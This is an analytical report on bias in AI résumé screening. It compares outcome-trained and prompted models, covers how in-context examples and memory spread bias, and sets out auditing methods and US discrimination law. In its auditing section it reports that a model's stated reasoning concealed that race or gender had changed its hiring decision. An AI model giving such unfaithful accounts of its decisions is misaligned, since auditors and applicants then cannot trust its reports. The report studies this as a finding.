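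Reversed labels are a hard test of whether examples in the prompt can override a model's training, because the model has already learned to recognize a positive review. Its training gives it much less basis for predicting whether a particular firm called back a particular accountant, so hiring records in the prompt would probably influence its output more easily.

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, measured how the influence of examples changes with their number and content. The task was generating data rather than selecting people. They gave four open models a set of example records, such as entries from the Adult census dataset, and asked for new records of the same kind, collecting 5,000 for each setting.

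The first experiment varied the share of examples that described Black people. The share of Black people in the generated records rose in a nearly straight line with the share in the examples. The models copied shifts in the examples more closely as the number of examples grew from 20 to 80.

Next, they varied how often women in the examples had a high income while keeping the rate for men at 50%. The rate for women in the generated records rose with the rate in the examples, and the rate for men stayed near 50%. The largest model, Qwen-70B, copied the pattern most closely. Granite-8B also copied a pattern that combined race and gender. When high incomes were more common among Black women and White men in the examples than among White women and Black men, the same was true in the records it generated. An auditor who compared only women with men, or only Black people with White people, could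 miss this pattern.

Recasens and colleagues describe the output as a mixture:

output ≈ (1 − α) × the model's own expectations + α × the pattern in the examples

Here α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of examples. If a model without examples predicted no gap between two groups, the examples showed a 20-point gap, and α were 0.5, the output would have a 10-point gap. The researchers offer the formula as a way to think about the problem and do not estimate α.

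A model asked to generate more records like those in its prompt is supposed to copy their statistics. A screening model is instead told to apply criteria, which could make α much smaller. But an employer that includes past cases presumably wants them to affect the score.

Choosing the examples in a prompt carefully can reduce bias. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) found that including more examples from underrepresented groups made classifications of tabular data fairer without reducing accuracy. But careful selection can't correct the labels. If a prompt includes five men and five women, and recruiters rejected the women unfairly, the model still learns the recruiters' bias.

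### Skewed records and ordinary documents

In *No Free Lunch*, an early test of how past cases affect predictions, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) stored the records of American students who took the 2009 PISA reading test. Four models, including GPT-4o, predicted whether other students had scored above 500. The researchers then falsified between 20% and 100% of the stored records, giving girls high scores and boys low ones. As the falsified share rose, most models' predictions became less fair between boys and girls.

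All four models were also less fair with the unaltered records than with no records. Girls outscored boys in reading in 2009, so part of this decline in fairness may reflect a real difference. In a separate question-answering test, retrieved documents made the models less likely to answer "I don't know", even when the documents contained no biased examples. This created more opportunities for biased answers.

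Ordinary documents have a less consistent effect. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements, first without retrieval and then with web pages found by keyword search (BM25) or embedding search (Contriever). The table shows how often they agreed, so lower is better.

| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Embedding search |
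|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three smallest models worse and the other four better. Search method and source affected the weakest model most. When the source was Wikipedia instead of general web pages, Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 16.7% of the statements after a keyword search and 43.1% after an embedding search.

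GPT-4o mini became fairer with web pages in this test and less fair with student records in the earlier one. The two tests used different tasks and different kinds of documents. A web page about a stereotype may criticise it, whereas a table of skewed results contains only a pattern to copy. So an employer cannot assume that a capable model that rejects openly prejudiced statements will also ignore unfair hiring records. Agreement with stereotypes is also an indirect measure of how a model would treat applicants.

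### Fairer search and its cost

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the search results instead of the model. They first ran each model with many arrangements of documents about men and women, and used a regression to estimate a weight for each position in the list. Their algorithm, FARO, then chooses documents by

adjusted relevance = relevance − μ × position weight × group

The group value is +1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man, and μ sets the strength of the correction. A negative μ raises documents about women, especially in the positions that most affect the answer. The algorithm tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is small.

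With two documents in the prompt, FARO raised the share of questions in which Llama chose the woman from 10% to about 51%, but it did so by using less relevant documents. The documents it selected scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant documents available and 0 means the least relevant of the top 20. Across the four models and three list lengths, relevance in the gender tests ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Relevance fell more than in a parallel test of political bias because the collection contained few suitable documents about women. With five documents, FARO reduced Gemma's bias only from a score of −0.42 to −0.25, where −1 means always choosing the man.

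Equal numbers were a sensible target because both answers to every question were correct. Applicants differ in their qualifications, so an employer would need a different target and would also have to know the gender of everyone in its files. More importantly, FARO balances who appears in the prompt but does not change the outcomes recorded in their files.

Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that works by instructing the model to discard biased documents before it answers. This could catch an openly sexist article, but it would probably miss an unfair rejection, which usually looks like any other rejection.

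### Assistants that remember a recruiter's choices

Past cases can enter a prompt even if the employer never uploads its hiring history. A hiring assistant can save a recruiter's choices as they happen and retrieve them for the next project.

Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure Inference as Memory*, describe such a system in a November paper from LinkedIn:

1. The assistant logs each event, such as accepting, archiving or contacting a candidate, and links related events.
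2. When it needs to infer what the recruiter wants, a language model searches an index of the log and retrieves the relevant events.
3. From the first five days of events, a model writes a set of rules about how the recruiter decides. If the recruiter first archived candidates in the wrong location but later accepted some, a rule might treat location as flexible.
4. Software measures how many of the recruiter's recorded decisions the rules predict correctly.
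5. The model revises the rules twice, and the system keeps the version with the highest agreement.

Agreement is simply

correctly predicted decisions / all recorded decisions

Another version used agreement as the reward for training an open model to write better rules. The prompted version found enough acceptable candidates in up to 39% fewer conversational turns than an assistant without memory.

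This is supervised learning because the recruiter's decisions are the labels, but it produces written rules instead of weights. If a recruiter tends to reject mothers, a rule that penalises career gaps will score higher because it predicts those decisions better, though a person could still read the rule and delete it.

The experiment could not reveal such a problem, because the researchers did not measure fairness and the 30 recruiters were simulated, judging candidates only on workplace type, location, skills, seniority and visa sponsorship. Even these preferences can be proxies for protected traits, since visa sponsorship is related to national origin and seniority to age. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), recruitment agency staff described real customers who were more direct and did not want new graduates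 or people close to retirement. An assistant that learned from those customers' choices would store age discrimination as a preference.

### Discrimination from remembered choices

In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) directly measured discrimination from this kind of memory. They created 1,000 simulated recruiters who chose candidates from a set of online biographies. The chance of choosing a man or a woman depended on the occupation's gender mix. An agent using GPT-4.1 summarised each recruiter's choices, searched for 20 candidates for a new request and re-ranked them to suit that recruiter. The researchers calculated each gender's share of attention, giving the first place more than four times the weight of the twentieth.

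In one experiment, the search had to return ten men and ten women. Re-ranking raised men's share of attention from 53% to 58% for recruiters who had chosen men before, and lowered it from 52% to 40% for those who had chosen women.

Memory may not explain all of this change. The simulated recruiters' choices followed the gender mix of each occupation, and the experiment did not include re-ranking without memory, so GPT-4.1 might have moved men up for some jobs and women up for others even without it. The text that the agent wrote is more direct evidence. From a handful of choices, the agent produced personalised search instructions that stated a gender preference in 60.5% of cases, and 73% of the memory summaries favoured or disfavoured candidates of one gender.

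Removing obvious signs of gender from the biographies nearly eliminated the effect of re-ranking. Men's share moved from 55% to 56% for recruiters who had chosen men, and from 39% to 40% for those who had chosen women. Words such as "actress" and "husband" remained, and some candidates still ranked below less relevant candidates of the other gender.

Gharat and colleagues also report a benefit from personalisation, with results more similar to the candidates a recruiter had shortlisted before (0.52 on their similarity scale, against 0.41 without it). But like the LinkedIn agreement score, the similarity score measures only how well the system matches past choices, whether or not those choices were fair.

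Bias can also build up over time. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, ran six models with three memory systems through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. Some of the user's questions included prejudiced stories, such as one blaming a setback at work on a demographic group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the models on decisions, including salary estimates, about people who differed in only one attribute. Bias grew over the exchanges and spread to groups and decisions unrelated to the original remarks.

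A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little, and its effect faded. Attaching a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it worked better, reducing the build-up of bias by more than half. *Memories That Discriminate* instead proposes giving hiring agents fairness instructions as they carry out each task. The tagging result suggests that employers should also control what enters the memory. However, the tags dealt with prejudiced remarks, which are easier to recognise than a biased pattern across many ordinary rejections.

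The form of the memory may also matter. *Recalling Too Well* found that three memory systems made models two to four times as likely to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs about science as they were with plain chat history. A hiring assistant with a similar system might defer more to a recruiter's habits than one that rereads the conversation.

A memory of past cases may become biased even if the recruiter using it has no prejudice. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly assign members of invented groups to jobs and see the results. The groups were equally able, but the models came to sort them into different jobs, more strongly than human participants did. Newer and larger models showed more of this sorting. The models generalized from a few early results to a whole group, then did too little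 to test the generalization. Most remedies had limited effects, but rewarding the models for exploring, an approach also used in Li, Raymond and Bergman's hiring algorithm, reliably reduced the sorting.

### Choosing what goes into the prompt

A useful test is whether a document would be different if the company had made different hiring decisions. A regulator's list of recognised nursing qualifications would be the same, but a job analysis might change because it relies on current staff. People can, however, read the job analysis and remove irrelevant items. Rules of this kind carry the least risk when the employer sends the same text with every application. If a search step chooses the rules separately for each applicant, it may find a strict passage for one and a lenient one for another.

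Evidence necessarily differs between candidates, so the employer should ask everyone for the same kinds of document. A work sample shows what the person can do. References and old performance reviews contain somebody else's judgement, which may be biased, and a web search will find much more about some people than others.

Worked examples fall between written criteria and historical outcome data. They carry less risk if people who know the job score a few résumés afresh, without seeing names or the original decisions. Past callbacks, hires and remembered accept-or-archive choices are outcome records, so putting them in a prompt amounts to training on outcomes. The employer should check their labels and proxies as carefully as it would for a trained model.

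An employer can measure how much past outcomes affect its own system's scores by scoring an application, reversing the outcomes in the retrieved cases, and scoring it again. If the score changes, the old decisions are influencing the new one. If the score never changes across many applications, the employer loses little by leaving the outcomes out.

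## Studies that compare trained and prompted models

Most experiments test only one design on its own data, so an employer can't use them to determine which design would do better on the same set of applications. A few studies compare outcome-trained and prompted models on the same cases, or compare a prompted model with people. Only one includes a commercial hiring product, and the company that sells the product ran the study.

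### Eightfold's Match Score

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models with Match Score, which the recruitment-software company Eightfold trains on employers' past decisions. The test used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés, and every model received the same redacted text and job description. Match Score also contains a custom language model, according to Eightfold's *General-purpose LLMs fall short in fair, accurate hiring*, so the comparison is between training on hiring outcomes and prompting, with language models on both sides.

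The prompt listed six criteria: relevant experience, industry, skills, length and seniority of experience, past job titles, and education. It instructed the models to reason step by step and, in capital letters, not to judge candidates on protected attributes. The prompt was far more explicit than the yes-or-no prompt in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, but it gave no numerical weights and did not define the evidence for each score. It also instructed the models to give more weight to recent experience, which could count against a parent returning from a career break.

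A candidate counted as successful if the employer held an on-site interview, sent an offer or hired the person. The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one successful and one unsuccessful candidate at random. Then

AUC = P(successful candidate scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.85 means the model puts the pair in the right order 85% of the time, counting each tie as half. To measure fairness, the researchers selected everyone at or above a model's median score and calculated impact ratios. The table gives the lowest ratio for any group.

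| Measure | Match Score | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.77 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5) |
| F1 score at the median cut-off | 0.753 | 0.749 (GPT-4.1) |
| Lowest impact ratio, gender | 0.933 | 0.997 (GPT-4o) |
| Lowest impact ratio, race | 0.957 | 0.809 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Lowest impact ratio, race and gender combined | 0.906 | 0.773 (GPT-4o) |

Eightfold writes that Match Score outperformed the language models "on every metric", but GPT-4o and o3-mini both had better gender ratios. Match Score's accuracy advantage nearly disappears in the F1 scores, which measure the yes-or-no decisions at the cut-off instead of the whole ranking. The evidence for the racial gap is stronger, because eight of the nine language models fell below the four-fifths threshold and the margins of error for Match Score and DeepSeek R1 do not overlap.

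Anzenberg and colleagues think the language models probably picked up imbalances from their training text, or reacted to wording that correlates with race or gender. Eightfold adds that such models may favour polished résumés and elite universities, and that they have never learned which candidates employers hire. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, since nobody changed a university or a phrase to see whether the score changed.

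### What the Eightfold numbers can support

Match Score was trained to predict employers' decisions, and the accuracy test measured how well it predicted them. The language models had no such training, so a lower AUC could mean that they rated ability inaccurately or that their ratings differed from employers' decisions, which may have been biased.

Match Score is also a product in use, and the paper does not state whether the recruiters who made these decisions could see its scores. If they could, the AUC is partly circular. Suppose a tool gives applicants random scores. For half the applicants, recruiters interview whoever scores in the top half, and for the rest they toss a coin. Three-quarters of the people they interview then have top-half scores, compared with one-quarter of the people they reject, and the tool's AUC is 0.75. That is close to the AUC of the best language models in the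 study, even though the scores contain no information about the applicants.

The racial ratios depend heavily on which groups set them. These are the selection rates for five of the seven racial groups:

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Black or African American | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% |

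GPT-4o's impact ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates, while its ratio between Black and White candidates is 0.96. Its high rate for Asian candidates might reflect an unfair preference, or Asian candidates might have applied for jobs that suited them better. Impact ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations. Anzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot account for who applies to which job, but they still attribute the differences to "inherent bias within the LLMs". They do not report how often the employers selected each group, so it is also unclear whether Match Score reduced an existing gap or whether there was no gap in the employers' selections.

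The median cut-off is also lenient. Many candidates share the median score, so Match Score and GPT-4o each selected well over half of all candidates. Shortlists are usually much smaller, and small differences between groups' scores then have a larger effect on the impact ratio. If two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the impact ratio is about 0.95 when an employer selects two-thirds of applicants and 0.84 when it selects a tenth.

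Eightfold does not explain how Match Score achieved its near-equal rates, which is the most useful thing an employer could learn from the study. The company's article describes a model "optimized for equitable outcomes across race, gender, and intersectional groups". The paper reports that the model was not trained on candidates' declared race or gender, and argues that outcomes are fairest when nobody considers those attributes. Developers cannot adjust a model to treat groups equally without using data on the groups at some stage, perhaps when they choose between versions, but neither document describes that stage.

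Eightfold tested nine models with only one prompt each, and newer models have since replaced them. Since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction of bias changed between model generations, the ratios for current models could be better or worse. Given these limits, Eightfold's study shows only that a model trained on hiring records can select racial groups at similar rates, at least with safeguards and a low cut-off, and that prompting a model with six written criteria and an instruction not to discriminate doesn't guarantee similar rates.

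### Predicting income from a table

Other comparisons use public datasets instead of applications. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, gave GPT-3.5 people's details from the Adult census data, such as age, occupation and education, and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its answers with those of a random forest and a small neural network trained on the same data.

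The study tested GPT-3.5 with no examples (zero-shot), with 50 labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot), with 50 examples whose labels were reversed, and after fine-tuning on the full training set. The last column shows the difference between the share of high-earning men and the share of high-earning women that each model identified correctly.

| Method | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Gap in recognising high earners |
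|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 89.8% | 74.2% | 48.3 points |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 89.9% | 78.1% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 68.2% | 61.4% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 91.5% | 79.9% | 7.1 points |
| Neural network | 91.7% | 81.9% | 12.3 points |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 recognised 84% of the high-earning men but only 36% of the high-earning women. Removing the person's sex from the prompt reduced the gap to 27 points. The prompt still included each person's family role, which can be "husband" or "wife", so the model could often infer their sex.

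Reversing the labels almost closed the gap, and Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias came from the model's pretraining. Accuracy fell sharply, however. Their figures imply that about 13% of the women and 30% of the men had high incomes. A model that answered "low income" for everybody would therefore have been right about 87% of the women and 70% of the men. That is more accurate than the model was with reversed examples, and it leaves no gap. Reversed labels may partly have counteracted a stereotype, but they also taught the model that education and experience predict low pay, and predictions that don't match the facts tend to be equally poor for everyone.

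The same happened with COMPAS, a dataset that records which defendants reoffended. Reversed labels cut the gap between African American defendants and others from 33 points to 8, but accuracy fell to 48% and 41%, worse than chance. With ordinary examples the gap was 21 points, close to the 20 points of the random forest and the neural network. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is also trained on outcomes, had the smallest gap (15 points) among the methods that kept reasonable accuracy, though it was about five points less accurate than the random forest.

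GPT-3.5, the oldest model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, was the only one that favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. These results are mainly of historical interest, but the method has a more recent successor.

### The same contest with newer models

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2026. It tested eight methods of correcting bias in conventional models against eight ways of choosing or altering the 16 examples in a prompt for GPT-4o mini. The tests covered sex and race in the Adult and COMPAS data, and sex and age in credit default records. The corrected conventional models' gaps were 48% to 60% smaller on average, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons.

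Part of that advantage comes from the corrections. Without them, the conventional models were fairer than zero-shot GPT-4o mini in four of the six tasks and less fair in the other two (sex in the COMPAS data and age in the credit data). An employer that trained a model on its records without corrections therefore could not assume that it would be fairer than a prompted model.

GPT-5, a stronger language model, still did worse than uncorrected conventional models on the Adult data. Without examples, it was 83% accurate and had a 32-point gap between men and women in recognising high earners, while the conventional models were 85% accurate with a 10-point gap. GPT-4o mini's gap was 18 points, so the more capable model was less fair here.

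Reversed labels also gave poor results in this study, which used a version that gave the disadvantaged group more favourable labels. In the Adult data, the gap between men and women was 16 points with reversed labels, compared with 8 points with randomly chosen examples and their real labels. In the COMPAS data, reversed labels halved the racial gap, but accuracy was 44%.

Earlier papers had reported much better results for prompting, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* traces some of the difference to their test data, which had equal numbers of men and women with high and low incomes. The gap in selection rates between men and women more than doubled when the test set had the real proportions instead. An employer should test a screener on the mix of applicants it receives, which won't have equal numbers of qualified and unqualified men and women.

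All these studies are weak evidence about hiring because they test a different task. Nobody can write job criteria for "earns more than $50,000 in the 1994 census". A conventional model can learn the answer from thousands of records, but a prompted model has to rely on general beliefs about who earns a lot, which is where stereotypes are most harmful. An employer that sets written criteria is instead checking whether an application contains certain evidence. The results are a good reason not to ask a language model to guess who will succeed from a table of personal details.

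### Equal treatment from weak models

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available language models, two of which had extra training on financial text, on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. It compared them with logistic regression, the simple weighted formula used in many scoring systems. When the prompt presented each application as a plain list of fields and values and included no examples, none of the ten predicted the recorded outcomes as well as the regression did.

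In recognising good applicants, Llama 3 8B had no gap between men and women in any country, whereas the regression had gaps of 1 to 8 points. But Azime and colleagues report that the language models often approved or rejected nearly everyone, and a model that gives every applicant the same answer has no gap. Models that did distinguish between applicants could have larger gaps, such as Gemma 2 27B's 17-point gap in the American data. The test sets held only about 120 to 290 people, so chance could account for many of the smaller differences.

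Including up to eight examples in the prompt improved the predictions, but in the Ghanaian data it produced gaps above 10 points with some record formats. Rewriting the fields as a sentence ("A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan") changed both accuracy and fairness. A bank that changed only the layout of its prompt would therefore need to test for bias again.

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in hospital data. The models had to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and which emergency patients at a second hospital would need intensive care. GPT-4 was the fairest model across race, sex and age, but it predicted too poorly to be safe for patients who need intensive care. Its AUC was 0.63 for the first task and 0.60 for the second, compared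 with 0.85 and 0.89 for conventional decision trees trained on local records. Retrieving five similar patients and adding their outcomes to the prompt raised GPT-4's AUC by only 0.01.

### Free text and small datasets

Prompted models do much better when the evidence is prose. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models with 11 conventional models and five smaller BERT-type language models. One task was to use the notes from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. DeepSeek-R1, with no training on the task, had an AUC of 0.91. The best fine-tuned BERT-type model had an AUC of 0.88, even though its earlier training had included notes from the same collection.

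Conventional models did better, however, when the evidence was a structured record of measurements. The best one, trained on the full dataset, predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.94, against 0.81 for GPT-5. But conventional models did worse when data were scarce. Those trained on ten examples reached 0.80 at most, while GPT-4o with an improved prompt and in-context examples reached 0.86.

Zhu and colleagues also found that zero-shot language models were generally fairer than conventional models, and that fine-tuning sometimes made disparities worse. This contradicts the income and credit results. The prompted models predicted well from notes, so weak prediction is a less convincing explanation for their fairness than it was for GPT-4's in the earlier hospital study.

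Death is also a better label than a hiring decision, because the recorded outcome does not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient. Résumé screening resembles the notes task because the evidence is mostly text and many employers have few past hires for any one job. Both similarities favour prompting. However, an employer cannot check its predictions for the people it rejects, while a hospital can check them for every patient.

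### GPT-4 beside human raters

In practice, the alternative to screening résumés with a prompted model is often a human recruiter. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with people on 736 real résumés for 20 job openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. Four students rated each résumé from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications, and GPT-4 rated the same four criteria. The students were not recruiters, but on a sample of 60 résumés their ratings correlated strongly with those of three industry experts.

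GPT-4's ratings agreed weakly with the students' ratings, with correlations of 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications. The most common cause of large disagreements, with 415 instances, was a difference in scoring rules. If a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 because the applicant met the requirement, while GPT-4 gave a 1. In 35 instances GPT-4 made something up or misread the text, for example by treating a job that required a bachelor's degree as open to people who had finished only high school.

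The students had met to agree on rules for each job, but GPT-4 had not received them. The researchers tested better prompts on 198 résumés with large disagreements. Defining the task and the scoring criteria raised the number of exact matches on certifications from 34 to 108. Adding step-by-step instructions and an example of a human rating raised it to 122. Matches on work experience hardly changed, going from 65 to 68. The sample exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because ratings chosen for being far apart tend to move closer on a second attempt. Even so, much of GPT-4's apparent poor judgement about certifications came from missing instructions in the prompt.

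The researchers then compared the average ratings of men with those of women, and of White applicants with those of four other racial groups. They divided each difference by the spread of the ratings, a measure called Cohen's d, on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The difference was larger in GPT-4's ratings in 11 of 20 comparisons and in the students' ratings in nine. The gap between GPT-4 and the students was statistically significant in only three comparisons. The students' ratings differed more between Asian and White applicants on work experience (0.77, against 0.33 for GPT-4) and on certifications (0.56 against 0.13). GPT-4's ratings differed more between men and women on certifications (0.38, against 0.03 for the students).

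So GPT-4's ratings differed between groups about as much as the human ratings did, but the differences were not the same ones. Some of them may be justified, since real applicants from different groups can have different experience, and the study had no independent measure of who was qualified. Vaishampayan and colleagues suggest having a person and a model rate résumés independently, then reviewing the cases where they disagree. This could catch errors that only one of them makes, but not a bias they share.

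### The comparisons side by side

No study here has compared a model trained on hiring records with a known bias to a model given detailed criteria for the same jobs, judging both against a standard independent of the records and the criteria. That experiment would matter most to an employer. Castleman and colleagues constructed pairs of résumés in which either one candidate is better qualified or both are equally qualified. These pairs could provide the standard, but the researchers tested only prompted models. In the table, "trained" means outcome-trained, and "gaps" are differences between demographic groups.

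| Study | Held constant | Measured | Design favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzenberg and colleagues | Redacted résumés and job descriptions | Match with employers' decisions; impact ratios | Trained on accuracy and race; prompted GPT-4o on gender |
| Liu and colleagues | Income, credit and reoffending records | Accuracy; gaps | Trained on both for income; reversed labels shrink gaps but ruin accuracy |
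| *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* | Datasets and test procedure | Accuracy; gaps | Trained with bias correction on both; without correction, prompted had smaller gaps in two of six tasks |
| Azime and colleagues | Loan records from three countries | Match with recorded outcomes; gender gaps | Trained on accuracy; unclear on gaps |
| Brown and colleagues | Hospital records | AUC; gaps by race, sex and age | Trained on accuracy; prompted GPT-4 on gaps |
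| Zhu and colleagues | Patients and prediction tasks | AUC; gaps | Prompted on notes, scarce data and gaps; trained on full structured records |
| Vaishampayan and colleagues | Real résumés, jobs and four criteria | Agreement with human raters; gaps | Neither GPT-4 nor the human raters |

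## Auditing, legal duties and human review

An employer can't determine from published comparisons whether its own screener is fair, because results change with the model, the prompt and the applicants. The employer has to test the system it uses, and in some places the law requires this testing.

### Finding and correcting a fault

Suppose two companies both penalise career gaps. One uses a model that learned the penalty from past hiring outcomes. The other prompts a model with the written criterion "no recent career gap".

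At the first company, nobody can find the penalty for résumé gaps by reading the model's thousands of weights. An auditor has to notice that women's selection rate is low, suspect that gaps are responsible, and confirm this by adding gaps to test résumés and removing them. Data scientists must then refit the model and test it again, because the new version may penalise part-time work instead.

At the second company, a manager can find the sentence and delete it the same day. But if the model also marks down carers under a criterion such as "evidence of commitment", the manager cannot tell from the text, and the company has to run the same experiments as the first.

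The model's explanations can't replace those experiments. A language model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what determined the score. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never revealed that race or gender had changed its decision.

An auditor can still treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If the model writes that it rejected someone for lack of payroll experience, the auditor adds that experience to the résumé and resubmits it. If the score stays low, the stated reason was at most part of the cause. The auditor then changes something in the original résumé that the explanation didn't mention, such as the name or the career gap. If the score moves, the explanation was incomplete. The auditor submits each version several times because scores can vary a little even when the text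 is identical.

A prompted screener can also change even if nobody at the company edits it, because some providers direct a general model name to whichever version is newest. Others let customers choose a fixed version, at least until the provider retires it. An outcome-trained model that the company runs itself stays the same until someone refits it.

### An audit for either design

The following audit needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so it works for both designs. The auditor first records everything that could affect a score, including the model version, the criteria, the company description, any retrieved documents and the cut-off.

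The first test uses matched candidates. Suppose the auditor makes a male and a female version of each of 1,000 applications and scores them separately. The verdict differs in 60 pairs, favouring the man in 42 and the woman in 18. The gap is (42 − 18) / 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. If the model favoured neither sex, each of the 60 differences would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The test résumés should include local clues to identity, such as languages and hobbies, as well as names.

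Next, the auditor compares selection rates among real applicants, which can reveal proxies that a name swap misses. The impact ratio needs a margin of error. If the two groups have selection rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% interval is roughly

ratio × e^(±1.96 × SE), with SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

If a screener advances 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.68 to 0.94, which is good evidence of a gap. With 100 of each, it runs from 0.48 to 1.34, so the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher rate. In a mixed system, the auditor should calculate the rates separately for each stage.

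The screener could pass both tests and still choose people badly. An employer can test whether either kind of model recognises the better candidate by using constructed résumés with known differences in qualifications, like those of Castleman and colleagues. To learn about real applicants, it also has to interview some of the people it would have rejected. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, it could pick 100 of the 9,000 rejected applicants at random and not tell the interviewers which ones they are. Even if none of the 100 is suitable, about 3% of the 9,000, or 270 applicants, could be.

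Finally, the employer keeps the matched and constructed résumés as a fixed test set and rescores them after every change. This means each refit or change of label for an outcome-trained model, and each new model version or prompt edit for a prompted one. The employer also rescores the set regularly for a prompted model, in case the provider has changed something without notice. Scoring the set twice at the start shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Some cases should stay hidden from whoever edits the criteria, or the prompt may gradually come to fit only the test.

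### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A criterion that awards points for being a man is plainly disparate treatment. It is less clear how courts should treat a preference that a model acquired in training and the employer never noticed, because disparate treatment normally requires intent.

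Disparate impact does not depend on proof of intent in the same way. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, after a company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, describes how such a claim now proceeds:

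1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A prompted screener that stores a score for each criterion makes the first and third steps of a disparate-impact case easier for the career-gap criterion, because totals recalculated without that criterion show how many more women would pass. In an outcome-trained model, the penalty for career gaps may be spread over many weights. Such a model can still be challenged, because Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. Finding an alternative would mean training other versions of the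 model and comparing them.

Title VII also limits how an employer may reduce a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The statute also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by group. Removing an irrelevant criterion before anyone applies is fairly safe. Reweighting records by group, as Amsterdam did, is closer to the forbidden adjustments and would be a legal risk for an American employer.

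### Validation against outcomes and against job content

For decades, the main federal guide to proving job-relatedness was the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. The document recognised the three kinds of validity introduced earlier. The Office of Legal Counsel counted the items of documentation that it called "essential" for each:

| Validity | What the employer has to show | Essential items | Design it fits best |
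|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of work behaviour | 34 | Outcome-trained model |
| Content | The procedure represents important parts of the job | 19 | Prompted model with criteria from a job analysis |
| Construct | The procedure measures a characteristic that matters for success | 25 | Either, if it claims to measure a trait |

A company whose model predicts hiring would still have to compare the model's scores with performance on the job, because being hired is not a work behaviour. The Guidelines also told employers to check performance measures for bias. Small samples make the comparison harder. A study needs about 85 employees to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2.

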